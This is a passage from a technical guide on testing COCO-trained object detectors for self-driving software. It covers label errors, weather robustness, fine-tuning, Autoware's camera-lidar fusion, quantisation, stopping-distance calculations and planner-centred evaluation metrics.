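A team can avoid this by checking recall as well as AP for the classes it cares about. Zimmermann and colleagues did so for YOLOv8l, a large YOLOv8 model trained on COCO. It detected 64.3% of the people in the validation images at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and an IoU limit of 0.5. Many of those it missed were probably small or partly hidden, and a lower confidence threshold would recover some of them. Still, the figure suggests that detecting people in ordinary photographs is not a solved problem.

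### Errors in the labels

Some of a detector's apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. Singh and colleagues inspected thousands of COCO's outlines and found that many were coarse, some objects had no label, and some groups of objects shared one outline. In the validation set they also found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines, which often gave the same object, such as an SUV, two different classes. A detector trained on such labels may switch between classes for one vehicle, and the Tempe crash showed that a change of class can be dangerous when the tracker is badly designed.

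They then corrected the labels and published the result as COCO-ReM. They redrew the outlines with SAM, a network that traces an object once a user has marked it with a box or a few points. They took missing objects from LVIS, a more thorough labelling of the same photographs, and checked the whole validation set by hand. The number of labelled objects rose from 36,781 to 40,689 in the validation set and from 860,001 to 1,093,027 in the training set, an increase of 27%. (They did not check the training set by hand.)

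If an object is missing its label, the network learns to treat it as background during training, and a correct detection of it counts as a false alarm during testing. But most of the objects added from LVIS were things that occur in groups, such as bananas, books and chairs, so the problem is probably smaller for people and vehicles.

Singh and colleagues scored fifty existing detectors on the corrected validation set. All of them did better than on the original, the strongest by 7.7 points, and many pairs of detectors swapped places in the ranking. In four detectors examined more closely, the gain came from redrawing the outlines, which raised their average AP from 49.6 to 57.3. Later corrections lowered it slightly, to 55.5. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the old and new labels gave similar scores.

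These scores compare outlines, but the YOLO detectors in driving software return boxes. A ragged outline often has nearly the same bounding box as a precise one, so the new ranking does not directly apply to those detectors. Ragged outlines matter little to a team using COCO to choose a pedestrian detector, particularly if it scores detections at an IoU threshold of 0.5. People with no label are a bigger concern.

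### Rain, snow and fog

COCO's validation photographs came from the same searches as its training photographs. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests detectors on 6,782 new, less familiar images, which show COCO's classes as sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade objects, and in bad weather. A standard Faster R-CNN detector that scored 37.4 AP on COCO averaged 16.4 AP on these images.

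That average reflects how the detectors handle images such as tattoos more than how they handle traffic. The weather images, 961 photographs with rain, snow or fog, are the ones relevant to driving, and the detectors' performance dropped less on them. In the table, the backbone is the part of the network that extracts patterns from the image before other layers turn them into boxes.

| Detector | AP on COCO | AP on weather images | Relative loss |
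|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 37.4 | 25.1 | 33% |
| The same, also trained on Objects365 | 42.1 | 30.1 | 29% |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 37.8 | 17% |
| DETR | 42.0 | 30.0 | 29% |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 30.2 | 32% |

Replacing the backbone halved the performance loss, while changing the later layers made little difference in most tests. The two DETR models score well on COCO, but Deformable DETR loses about as much performance in bad weather as the plain Faster R-CNN.

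Detectors with a higher COCO score generally do better on unusual images too, so Mao and colleagues also calculated how far each one departs from that trend. They fitted a line to 11 older detectors and defined

effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

DETR scored 42.0 on COCO, which predicts a score of 18.9 on COCO-O. It scored only 17.1, so its effective robustness is about −1.8. The Faster R-CNN with the PVTv2-B2 backbone had an effective robustness of +4.3. Mao and colleagues could not explain why the DETR models did badly.

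Training methods also matter. YOLOX-S, a small relative of the detector in Autoware, scored 19.8 on COCO-O with its usual training and 17.7 without MixUp, a technique that blends pairs of training images. Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors and suspected that much of the recent progress came from larger training sets. They also warned that a very large training set may already include images of these kinds.

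The 33% loss can't be attributed to weather alone. Mao and colleagues found the images by searching for combinations such as "fog" plus the names of objects, so the scenes differ from those in COCO, with different objects at different sizes. The score also covers all 80 classes, not just road users. Measuring the effect of fog alone requires a matched pair of clear and foggy images, which a simulator can render.

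### Further training on driving images

Most teams fine-tune a COCO-trained detector before putting it in a car, which means they train it further on labelled driving images. If the list of classes changes, they first replace the network's last layers. They usually train in smaller steps than before so that the network keeps what it has learned about edges, textures and shapes.

The gaps that fine-tuning fills depend on the driving dataset. BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos from US roads, separates riders from pedestrians, has a class for traffic signs and records the colour of traffic lights. nuImages has classes for cones, barriers and debris. The camera labels in the Waymo Open Dataset cover only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a detector fine-tuned on them alone would no longer report traffic lights or stop signs. All three datasets consist of images taken from moving vehicles,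 with far more distant cars and pedestrians than a photo collection contains.

Training on more driving images raised YOLOv5's mAP by about 7 points in a study by Karbouj and colleagues. That study compared two amounts of driving data, not a detector before and after fine-tuning.

A direct before-and-after comparison needs care because the class lists differ. BDD100K labels a cyclist "rider", while a COCO-trained detector would return "person". The team has to map one list onto the other and score only the classes that both detectors can report. Otherwise, every cyclist the original detector found will be counted as a miss.

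Fine-tuning can also make a network worse at what it could do before, a problem known as forgetting. One way to limit this is to keep the old images in the training mix. Empirisch Tech, a company in Vienna, did this when it added traffic cones as an 81st class to a COCO-trained YOLOX-L. It trained the resulting detector, *YOLOX-Pylon-L*, on about 30,000 cone images together with COCO's training set, 147,000 images in all.

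By the company's own measurements, AP on the original 80 classes fell from 49.7 to 48.5. Cones scored 78.6, second only to bears at 79.7 and ahead of people at 61.6 and bicycles at 37.5. The size of the network and the amount of computation it needed stayed the same.

The cone score comes from images that Empirisch Tech held back from its own collection, which usually resemble the training images. The detector may have much more trouble with a cone lying on its side in the rain on another continent. The easy new class also raises the overall score. Averaged over 81 classes, the AP is 48.9, above the 48.5 for the original 80, although the detector has become a little worse at those.

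A drop of 1.2 points averaged over 80 classes totals 96 points, which could be spread evenly or fall in large part on a few classes. Empirisch Tech publishes class-by-class scores only for the new model, so a buyer who cares about pedestrians would need to run both versions on the same images and compare their recall for people.

Combining datasets can also teach the network to ignore objects it should detect. If nobody labelled the people in the cone images, or the cones in the COCO images, training treats those objects as background. Teams can avoid this by labelling every class in every image, or by excluding the unlabelled classes from the loss for that image. Empirisch Tech does not say in its description whether it did either.

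### A hazard without a box

Fine-tuning with more classes works for cones because a cone has edges that a labeller can draw a box around. In July 2026, Zoox, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, recalled the software on 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, which has no such edges.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the event behind the recall. On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid the scene of an active fire. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox found no injuries and no similar events in its records, and released updated software to the affected vehicles on 15 July.

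Zoox left the field for the cause blank and did not name a camera, detector or training set, so it did not blame a COCO-trained detector. It described the update as an improvement to its software's existing ability to detect smoke.

Even so, the case shows a limit of adding classes. Two careful people could draw very different boxes around the same cloud of smoke, so an IoU threshold means little with such labels. Smoke also varies in density, and a car needs an estimate of visibility. Software can estimate visibility for the whole image or label the smoke pixel by pixel, but neither method produces the boxes that COCO's AP measures.

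A cone class would not have helped at first either, because the fire crew had not closed off the scene when the vehicle arrived. They placed cones across two of the three lanes only after it had reversed. The wider problem is not confined to Zoox. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that the head of NHTSA had written to companies about several cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes.

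An engineer can still test a COCO-trained detector in simulated smoke by measuring how many of the people and vehicles in the smoke it finds. If it finds none, it outputs an empty list, just as it would for a clear, empty road. The car needs some other component to distinguish a smoke-filled road from an empty one.

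## Which detectors driving software uses, and which one to test

Two detectors of the same design can fail on different images if they were trained on different data. To learn about a vehicle, a team therefore needs to know which weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and settings it uses. Autoware documents much of this, but for commercial systems testers mostly have to rely on talks and papers.

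### YOLOX in Autoware

Autoware starts its components from a launch file, a script that determines which detectors run. With the default file, YOLOX detects only traffic lights. If a vehicle builder picks one of the camera-lidar files instead, a second YOLOX detector also runs and detects road users. Test results for that second detector don't apply to a car that runs the default file.

*tensorrt_yolox*, a developer's copy of the package's documentation that may lag behind the current code, describes the road-user detector. The detector's most capable model is based on YOLOX-s, a small YOLOX network, and takes images of 960 × 960 pixels. One output head returns boxes, and the other returns a segmentation mask that gives every pixel one of 16 labels, such as road, person, vegetation or sky. A version that returns only boxes needs less computation.

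An optional filter uses the mask to remove lidar points that belong to uninteresting things, such as the sky, before the software groups the rest into clusters. If the mask labelled a small pedestrian as background, the filter could delete her points. To prevent this, the software draws the detector's boxes for pedestrians, bicycles and other small objects over the mask if they score at least 0.3. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to draw, so the filter can still delete her points when the mask is wrong.

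The package passes six classes to the rest of the stack: car, truck, bus, bicycle, motorcycle and pedestrian. COCO has all six, and the package also accepts the COCO models that YOLOX's developers publish. However, Autoware's label file does not fit those models, because it matches names to class numbers by their order. COCO's class 0 is "person", so with Autoware's file every detected person gets the name on its first line. With a label file in COCO's order, the package labels people as pedestrians, but it passes on stop signs and dogs as "unknown".

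The package's documentation does not list the images that Autoware's developers used to train the 960-pixel model, so it leaves unclear whether training began with COCO. According to *tensorrt yolo*, the models in an older package were converted directly from the official weights, which for YOLO models usually come from training on COCO.

Documentation for a detector doesn't prove that anyone runs it. Autoware Foundation's *autoware tensorrt rtmdet* describes a detector with COCO-trained weights, a label file and instructions. But according to a September 2026 entry in the changelog in ROS Index's *autoware_internal_perception_msgs*, the developers had abandoned the effort and never merged the code.

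### How a box meets the lidar

Autoware Foundation's *autoware_image_projection_based_fusion* lists five ways of combining camera results with lidar. The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works.

| Method | What the camera adds | Likely effect of a missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster fusion | A class for each lidar cluster that overlaps a box | Her cluster gets no class from the camera, or the software drops it |
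| Detected-object fusion | A class for 3D objects that the lidar detector is unsure of | None if the lidar detector is sure of her, otherwise she may be lost |
| PointPainting | Extra information on each lidar point, which a 3D detector then uses | The 3D detector has less to go on |
| Point-cloud fusion | An area in which to look for small unknown objects | The software does not look there |
| Segmentation fusion | A mask for removing lidar points | Depends on the mask |

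Autoware Foundation's *roi_cluster_fusion* describes the first method, in which the software projects each cluster into the image and compares it with the detector's boxes by IoU. A box around the right person can therefore fail to label that person's cluster if the two overlap too little. The second method is less strict. In the version *roi_detected_object_fusion* describes, a 3D object passes without any check against the camera if its probability of existing is above a threshold.

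False alarms usually do harm only if there are some lidar points near them. The exception is Autoware's optional camera detector for pedestrians and cyclists, which turns 2D boxes into 3D objects and sends them to the tracker on their own channel.

A slow detector can have the same effect as one that detects nothing. By default, if the lidar data arrives first, the software waits up to 0.05 seconds for the camera boxes, then publishes the result without any that are missing. If the boxes arrive first, it waits up to half a second for the lidar data, because it has nothing to fuse without it.

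These timing rules can spoil a simulated test. On the vehicle in Autoware's example, the lidar takes 100 milliseconds to sweep around the car, and each of six cameras fires as the sweep passes it. The default settings therefore expect the images to be between 10 and 93 milliseconds later than the lidar's timestamp. If a simulator gives all the sensors the same timestamp and nobody changes the settings, the boxes from three of the six cameras would fail to match in the simpler of the two matching modes, which tolerates a difference of 50 milliseconds. The simulated car would then ignore pedestrians on some sides even though the detector had found them all.

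### Autoware's traffic-light detector

By default, Autoware searches for traffic lights only in the parts of the image where its map places them. It projects the mapped position of each light on the route into the image and marks a rough region around it. YOLOX-s then finds the light's exact outline within that region, and a separate classifier reads the colour and any arrows. A temporary light at roadworks that is missing from the map would get no region, so this detector would miss it.

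According to the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_fine_detector*, the developers fine-tuned a pretrained YOLOX model on about 17,000 images of Japanese traffic lights from TIER IV, a Japanese company that helps develop Autoware. The detector discards boxes with a score below 0.3. If it finds no light, it returns a region of zero size.

The classifiers also learned from Japanese traffic lights. Autoware Foundation's *Training and deploying models* reports accuracies of 99.76% and 99.81% on 10,000 test images for the two versions that read traffic lights for vehicles. These figures don't carry over to other countries. Japanese lights for cars usually have their lamps side by side, while a simulator may show them stacked. If the detector misses a stacked light, the team learns that it needs retraining for that kind of light, but learns little about how it would do in Japan.

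A COCO-trained YOLO is a poor substitute for Autoware's traffic light detector because it would search the whole image, which Autoware has already narrowed down, and wouldn't report the light's colour. A team that needs to detect other lights can retrain YOLOX, starting with the Autoware Foundation's sample set of 1,062 cropped images.

Engineers can also run Autoware's real traffic light module in the CARLA simulator, using the commands in autoware_carla_launch's *Run Carla with one Autoware, with traffic light module enabled*. The autoware_carla_launch developers warn that enabling the module uses more computing resources and can make the car's position estimate unstable at startup. In a closed-loop test, a crash caused by an overloaded workstation could be mistaken for a perception failure.

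### Apollo, openpilot and the commercial systems

Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, has changed its camera detector several times. Releases from 2018 used a YOLO-type network that also estimated each object's 3D size and heading. Version 7.0 added SMOKE, which predicts 3D boxes directly from a single image. Later code includes a detector that combines images from several cameras into a single top-down view. The term "the Apollo detector" is therefore ambiguous without a version number and model name.

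Comma.ai publishes the code and model weights for openpilot, its driver-assistance software. Openpilot's network outputs a path for the car, the lane lines, the road edges and estimates for the vehicles ahead. It doesn't output bounding boxes, so a tester has to evaluate the path or the vehicle estimates.

At a public event in 2021, Tesla showed a network that merges images from eight cameras into a single top-down scene. A year later it presented an occupancy network, which marks the occupied parts of the surrounding space, whether or not it can classify the objects there. Both talks came before Tesla switched to an end-to-end design in 2024.

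In 2024 Waymo published EMMA, a large network that plans a path from camera images and can also detect objects in 3D. Waymo presented it as research, and its cars also carry lidar and radar. Mobileye has described two separate perception systems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each meant to support driving on its own.

Talks and papers like these show which type of network driving software used at a certain date. They do not include weights that a tester could run, and the software in a car may have changed several times since. Without the weights, a team can still test a car from outside, for instance by showing it traffic signs, but this tests the whole vehicle, not just the detector.

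### Boxes or paths

A network that builds a top-down view of the scene starts by extracting patterns from each camera image. It then estimates how far away they are, places them on a flat grid around the car, and detects objects on the grid.

Autoware Foundation's *METEOR for Autoware (meteor)* describes a recent example, with weights exported in September 2026. METEOR takes eight camera images and the car's speed. Its grid reaches 80 metres in one direction and 50 in the other, with cells 20 centimetres wide. A half-metre-wide pedestrian covers two or three cells at any distance, although the image holds less information about a distant one.

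METEOR produces twelve kinds of output from the same internal features, including 2D boxes in ten classes, 3D boxes, traffic light states, and three possible paths for the next three seconds with steering and braking values. It has no Autoware node yet, and the developers say it must not control a vehicle on public roads. They have not published its accuracy. According to the model card, Anthropic's Claude wrote the project while humans set goals and reviewed results, and no human labelled any of the training data.

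METEOR gives a fairly concrete example of the disagreement about what to test. One argument for testing detectors is that engineers can inspect the boxes a detector outputs. A fixed rule determines whether each box is right or wrong, and a team can score a very large number of images without driving. A path is harder to score because braking early, braking late and steering around a pedestrian may all be acceptable.

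The reason to test the path is that boxes may no longer determine what the car does. METEOR outputs boxes and paths separately, so its 2D head could miss a pedestrian while the path still stops short of her. The head could also draw a perfect box around her while the path runs through it, and a detector test would count that as a success. If Nebot and Berrio Perez are right that end-to-end designs are becoming dominant, detector tests will apply to fewer and fewer cars.

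Whether to test the detector's boxes depends mostly on how the driving software uses them. Where the tracker and planner receive the boxes, as in Autoware's camera-lidar setups, a missed detection can affect braking in a known way and is worth testing for. In a network like METEOR, the test has to judge the path instead. The boxes still help explain why a path was bad, since a missing box suggests that the network did not recognize the person.

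Some end-to-end networks are trained on synthetic images, which complicates testing them in simulation. Autoware also has a node for VAD, a network that plans from six cameras. The model card *tensorrt vad* describes weights trained on data from CARLA, so testing them in CARLA measures performance on the kind of images used in training, which is the easiest case. METEOR's developers added bad weather to its training data by using an Nvidia image generator to redraw real scenes, so tests with images from the same generator could also overstate its performance.

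### Deployed weights, a fine-tuned copy or a stand-in

A team testing a modular stack can choose from three candidate detectors. The best is the one that runs in the vehicle, with the same weights and settings. If it misses a pedestrian in a simulated image, the team knows that this detector fails on this image, but not yet whether the vehicle would hit the pedestrian.

An outside group without those weights can fine-tune a public detector of the same design on driving images. If this substitute fails, the deployed detector may fail too, especially if the cause is something they share, such as a small input image or a class that neither learned. A failure caused by the training data is much weaker evidence, because the group chose its own images. Even adding one class can change the results for the others, as it did for Empirisch Tech.

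The easiest detector to test is a public COCO-trained YOLO, used as a stand-in for the vehicle's own detector. Many studies do this, including the stop-sign tests by Vassilev and colleagues. A failure in such a test is evidence only about the stand-in, because it may come from a gap in COCO that the vehicle's developers fixed in their own detector long ago.

Stand-ins are still useful for finding images worth checking. Suppose a stand-in misses the pedestrian in 200 of 10,000 simulated images. The team runs the deployed detector on those 200 images, and it misses her in 50 (25%). The team also runs it on 1,000 images drawn at random from the other 9,800, and it misses her in 20 (2%).

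The deployed detector fails on 25% of the images the stand-in failed on and 2% of the other 9,800, so failures are about twelve times as common among the images the stand-in picked out. Testing only those images would have led the team to 50 failures and missed 196 others. A clean result from a stand-in is therefore very weak evidence that the deployed detector works, and a team should always run the random sample too.

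### Settings that change the result

Even with the right weights, a test can measure a different detector, most obviously because of image size. TIER IV's 2023 slides, *Edge AIのためのDNN推論処理の最適化* ("Optimising neural-network inference for edge AI"), show camera frames of 1,920 × 1,280 pixels that the software shrinks to fit 960 × 608. If it keeps the picture's proportions, the scale is 608/1,280, or 0.475, and the pedestrian at 80 metres in the earlier example shrinks from 35 pixels tall to about 17.

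In a stand-in detector's 640-pixel input, she would span 12 pixels. She would have to be within about 56 metres to appear as large as she does to the vehicle's detector at 80 metres. A study that ignored this difference could report a dangerous loss of range that the vehicle does not have.

Thresholds cause similar confusion. For its 2021 release of YOLOv3, Ultralytics measured accuracy at a confidence threshold of 0.001 and speed at 0.25. The low value is normal for computing AP, but no car would act on boxes that score 0.001. Autoware's road-user detector has a default of 0.3, but some of its model files contain fixed thresholds for confidence and NMS, and with those files the software ignores the user's values. A tester can check whether the confidence setting works by raising it to 0.9 and seeing whether any boxes disappear.

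The conversion for the vehicle's chip is harder to notice. To save time and power, engineers often store a network's values as 8-bit integers (INT8), which have only 256 levels. A calibration step runs sample images through the network and chooses the range that those levels should cover. Suppose most values in a layer lie between 0 and 6, but a few reach 60. Covering the full range makes the steps between levels ten times as large as they would be if the range ended at 6, but ending it there turns every larger value into 6, and those values may be the ones that signal an object.

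Nvidia's conversion software offers both approaches: MinMax calibration, which covers the full range, and entropy calibration, which may cut off rare extremes. TIER IV's *TensorRT YOLOXP for Effcient Multitask Inference* warns that entropy calibration causes a "crucial accuracy drop" in YOLOX and recommends MinMax. TIER IV does use entropy calibration for a version of the network that it built to limit internal values to 6, which leaves no extremes to cut off.

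The hardware can limit the choice of calibration method. Nvidia's Xavier and Orin vehicle computers have an accelerator besides the graphics processor, and according to TIER IV it supports only a form of entropy calibration. The same YOLOX weights could therefore work well on one part of the chip and badly on another. The 16-bit conversion in the earlier litter test did no harm, but that result does not extend to 8 bits.

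The converted file also depends on the hardware. The Autoware Foundation does not distribute converted files for METEOR, because each one works only with a particular type of graphics processor and version of Nvidia's software. A workstation and a car therefore run different files made from the same weights. Before a large test campaign, a team should run a few thousand images through both files and compare their recall for small pedestrians, where rounding errors are most likely to push a score below the threshold.

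Licences can limit which detector a team may use. The chipmaker NXP lists Apache 2.0 as the original licence for YOLOX in *YOLOX Detection Ara240*, its conversion of the model for one of its own processors. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use without requiring a team to publish its own code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed Ultralytics' YOLOv5 under AGPL-3.0 in 2024. That licence requires anyone who distributes the software, or lets others use a modified version over a network, to offer those recipients or users the source code on the same terms. Private tests on a company's own computers do not normally trigger this requirement, but shipping the detector in a car or selling a testing service built on a modified copy might.

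## Deciding what counts as a dangerous failure

Suppose the labelled objects in a scene are eight parked cars far down the road and two pedestrians in the lane ahead. One detector misses only two of the parked cars, and another misses only the two pedestrians. Both have a recall of 0.80 over the whole scene, although only a car using the second detector is likely to hit somebody. COCO's AP would separate people from cars, but it wouldn't account for where they are on the road.

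To set a pass criterion, a team has to decide which objects the detector must find, how early, how accurately and for how long it must detect them, and how many false alarms it may produce. Physics largely determines how early the detector must find an object.

### Stopping distance

A car moving at speed v with a reaction time t travels v × t before it starts to brake. The brakes then have to remove its kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is the car's mass. The friction force between tyres and road is at most μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². Energy equals force times distance, which gives the braking distance d:

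½mv² = μmg × d, so d = v² / (2μg)

The mass cancels out, and the whole stopping distance is

v × t + v² / (2μg)

At 50 km/h, a car with a reaction time of 1 second travels 13.9 metres before braking. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.75, it needs another 13.1 metres to stop, or 27 metres in total. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.25, braking takes 39.3 metres and the total is 53 metres.

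Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same formula for their stop-sign tests. They give friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. The reaction times they cite for Google's and Mercedes-Benz's automated cars in California average 0.82 to 0.93 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds. At 50 km/h, an extra half second of reaction time adds about 7 metres to the stopping distance.

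They also call the result a comfortable stop, which seems too generous because a friction coefficient of 0.75 means slowing at 7.4 m/s², the rate of emergency braking. At a gentler 3 m/s², the car would need 46 metres to stop, even on a dry road.

The detector has to find the pedestrian before the car reaches this distance, and then keep detecting her. With the camera from the earlier examples and a 640-pixel input, she is about 35 pixels tall at 27 metres and 18 pixels tall at 53 metres. A wet road therefore roughly halves the size at which the detector must find her, even without any effect of rain on the image.

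### Which objects matter

The simplest rule selects objects by class. Zimmermann and colleagues label an image unsafe if the detector misses even one person at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and they ignore all other classes. This rule works for photographs with no distance information, but it treats a person on a far pavement the same as one in the lane.

In a simulator, the team knows the car's path and can use it to decide which failures are dangerous. A car 27 metres away at 50 km/h would reach a pedestrian's position in 1.9 seconds if it did not brake. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.9 metres in that time, so someone standing 2 metres from the lane could be in it when the car arrives. If the car were 53 metres away, the pedestrian could walk 5.7 metres before it arrived. A test that counts only people already in the lane would therefore leave out those about to step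 off the kerb.

Relevance can also be a matter of degree. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, give each object three scores from 0 to 1, based on its distance, whether it is on a collision course with the car, and the time left until a collision. The object's criticality is a weighted sum of these scores, and recall then counts each object in proportion to its criticality. If each parked car in the opening example has a criticality of 0.1 and each pedestrian 0.9, the total is 2.6. The first detector's weighted recall is 2.4/2.6, or 0.92, and the second's is 0.8/2.6, or 0.31.

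The cut-offs need to be chosen carefully. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give the example of a distance score that falls to zero beyond 30 metres, which is just enough distance to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road but not on a wet one.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) describes a score that counts only unoccluded objects that affect the plan. Leaving out a person who is completely behind a van makes sense, because no camera can see her. But a child half hidden by the van is one of the most dangerous cases on the road, so a team should exclude only objects that are almost entirely out of view.

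### Persistence and position

A tracker may ignore an object until it has been detected in several frames. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of scoring detectors using CARLA. In that study, the planner received an object only after it had been tracked for four consecutive frames. At 20 frames per second, the fourth frame comes 0.15 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h moves about 2 metres in that time.

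The delay grows quickly if the detector misses the pedestrian in some frames. Suppose the tracker needs detections in four consecutive frames and the frames are independent. A detector that finds the pedestrian in 80% of frames takes 7 frames on average to find her four times in a row. One that finds her in 50% of frames takes 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds, in which the car travels 21 metres. The team has to include this delay in the reaction time or add the distance travelled to the stopping distance.

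Gaps in detection also matter after the detector first finds an object. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a sudden drop in confidence could make the driving software stop braking too early, so their stop-sign rule requires confidence to stay above a threshold. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second without braking.

The acceptable size of a position error depends on its direction. Suppose a truck 8 metres long is stopped ahead, with its rear 27 metres away. One detector places it 2 metres too far away and another places it 2 metres too near. Seen from above, each predicted box overlaps 6 metres of the truck, and the box and truck together span 10 metres, so the IoU is 0.6 in both cases. Placing the truck too far away is more dangerous because the car would brake too late.

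Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that separates the two errors by multiplying two numbers:

- **Coverage:** the share of the true object, as seen from the car, that the predicted box covers.
- **Distance ratio:** the true distance divided by the predicted distance, capped at 1. The score uses the geometric mean of this ratio for the object's nearest point and its two outermost visible corners.

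The box that is too near scores 1. The box that is too far covers 87% of the truck's outline and has a distance ratio of 0.93, so it scores 0.81. (Anyone implementing this should note that the printed formula has a maximum where the description calls for a minimum.)

Liao and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, with a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. They report that this cut the model's collision rate by nearly 30%.

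*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* does not count a predicted box as a match if its nearest surface is farther away than the real object's by more than a fixed margin. That margin should be smaller than the gap the planner leaves between the car and the object. If the planner aims to stop the car 3 metres short of an object, a 2-metre error leaves a gap of 1 metre.

A YOLO box doesn't include distance, but some camera-only systems estimate it from the bottom edge of the box by assuming that the road is flat, so an error in the box can become a distance error. If the camera from the earlier examples is 1.5 metres above the road, the feet of a pedestrian 27 metres away appear 92 pixels below the horizon in the full-size image. If the bottom of the box is 5 pixels too high, the estimated distance is 28.5 metres. For a pedestrian 53 metres away, the same error gives an estimate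 of 59 metres.

### How many false alarms are acceptable

The criterion also has to limit false alarms, because a detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would never miss one. The main danger of a false alarm is that the car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind. If two cars brake equally hard from 50 km/h and the driver behind takes 1 second to react, she needs a gap of at least 14 metres to avoid a crash, so she would hit the car in front if she were following at 10 metres.

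Short false alarms do less harm. Emergency braking for 0.2 seconds on a dry road slows the car by only about 5 km/h. But even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 108,000 images an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 images would mean about 11 an hour. A tracker can filter out those that last a single frame, but not a poster that the detector misclassifies as a person for a whole second. The limit should therefore apply to false alarms that are in the car's path and last long enough to trigger braking.

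Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested keeping every box with high criticality, however low its confidence. In one scene, this recovered a bus that the detector had found but scored below its confidence threshold of 0.55. Across all scenes, however, the planned paths moved slightly further from those planned with the true boxes, because the software also kept many boxes for objects that did not exist.

The table gives an example criterion for pedestrians, for a car at 50 km/h on a wet road. The stopping distance and the width of the area come from the calculations above, and the other limits are illustrative.

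| Part of the criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Covers every pedestrian within 6 metres of the car's path who is at least partly visible |
| Distance | The tracker passes her to the planner before the car is 53 metres away |
| Persistence | No later gap lasts more than 0.2 seconds |
| Position | The estimate is never more than 1 metre too far away |
| False alarms | At most one in 100 hours lasts four frames or more in the car's path |

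The developers of SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians, published numerical requirements of this kind.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Writing such limits means deciding in advance which errors matter. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed measuring how much an error changes the car's plan. They first trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive, using 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The network's input is a map and the bounding boxes of surrounding objects over the past two seconds, all seen from above. Its output is the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre cell of a grid, for each quarter-second over roughly the next four seconds.

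To score a detector, they run this planner twice on the same scene, first with the true boxes and then with the detector's boxes. They compare the two results using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

PKL = sum of P × ln(P / Q) over all cells and time steps

P is the probability with the true boxes, and Q is the probability with the detector's boxes. The detector's final score, called planning KL-divergence or PKL, is the average over all scenes. Perfect boxes give a score of zero, and higher scores are worse.

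In a simple example, the planner considers a single time step and two possible positions, one where the car has stopped for a pedestrian and one where it has driven on. With the true boxes, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses a distant parked car, that probability might fall to 0.88, which adds only 0.002 to the PKL. If the detector misses the pedestrian, it might fall to 0.1, which adds 1.76.

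Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. When they removed cars that were close or fast, PKL rose, but NDS hardly changed. False alarms raised PKL most when they were on the self-driving car's likely path.

Philion and colleagues then showed crowd workers scenes with two sets of detection errors, which PKL and NDS ranked in opposite orders. In 79% of 730 answers, the workers agreed with PKL about which set was more dangerous. The researchers say it is not clear that all the workers understood the task.

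Schreier and colleagues checked this kind of score against driving results instead of opinions. They trained eight designs of lidar detector, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and used the 16 resulting detectors to drive 36 routes in CARLA. They did not test PKL itself, but their planner-centred scores measured the distance in metres between the paths planned with true boxes and with detected boxes. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the driving results, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

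| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between the paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Distance between the ends of the paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-centred scores did worse than plain average precision, especially for collisions. Average precision weighted towards nearby objects had a correlation of 0.955 with collisions, higher than anything in the table. All these correlations may be inflated, because half of the detectors were only half trained and the 16 probably differed a lot in quality, whereas detectors of similar quality are harder to rank. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner.

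Liao and colleagues report similar figures from their earlier simulations. The correlation with collision rate was 0.699 for mean average precision, 0.806 for NDS, and 0.925 for a version of NDS that includes their position score. The highest correlation was therefore for a score they designed themselves. For complete driving models, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found that open-loop scores agreed with closed-loop results even less than previous studies had reported.

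PKL measures any change of plan, including harmless ones. A false alarm on a clear road that cuts the probability of driving on from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 1.76, the same as the missed pedestrian. Ceccarelli and Montecchi also warn that PKL does not measure safety, because even a small difference between two paths can be unsafe.

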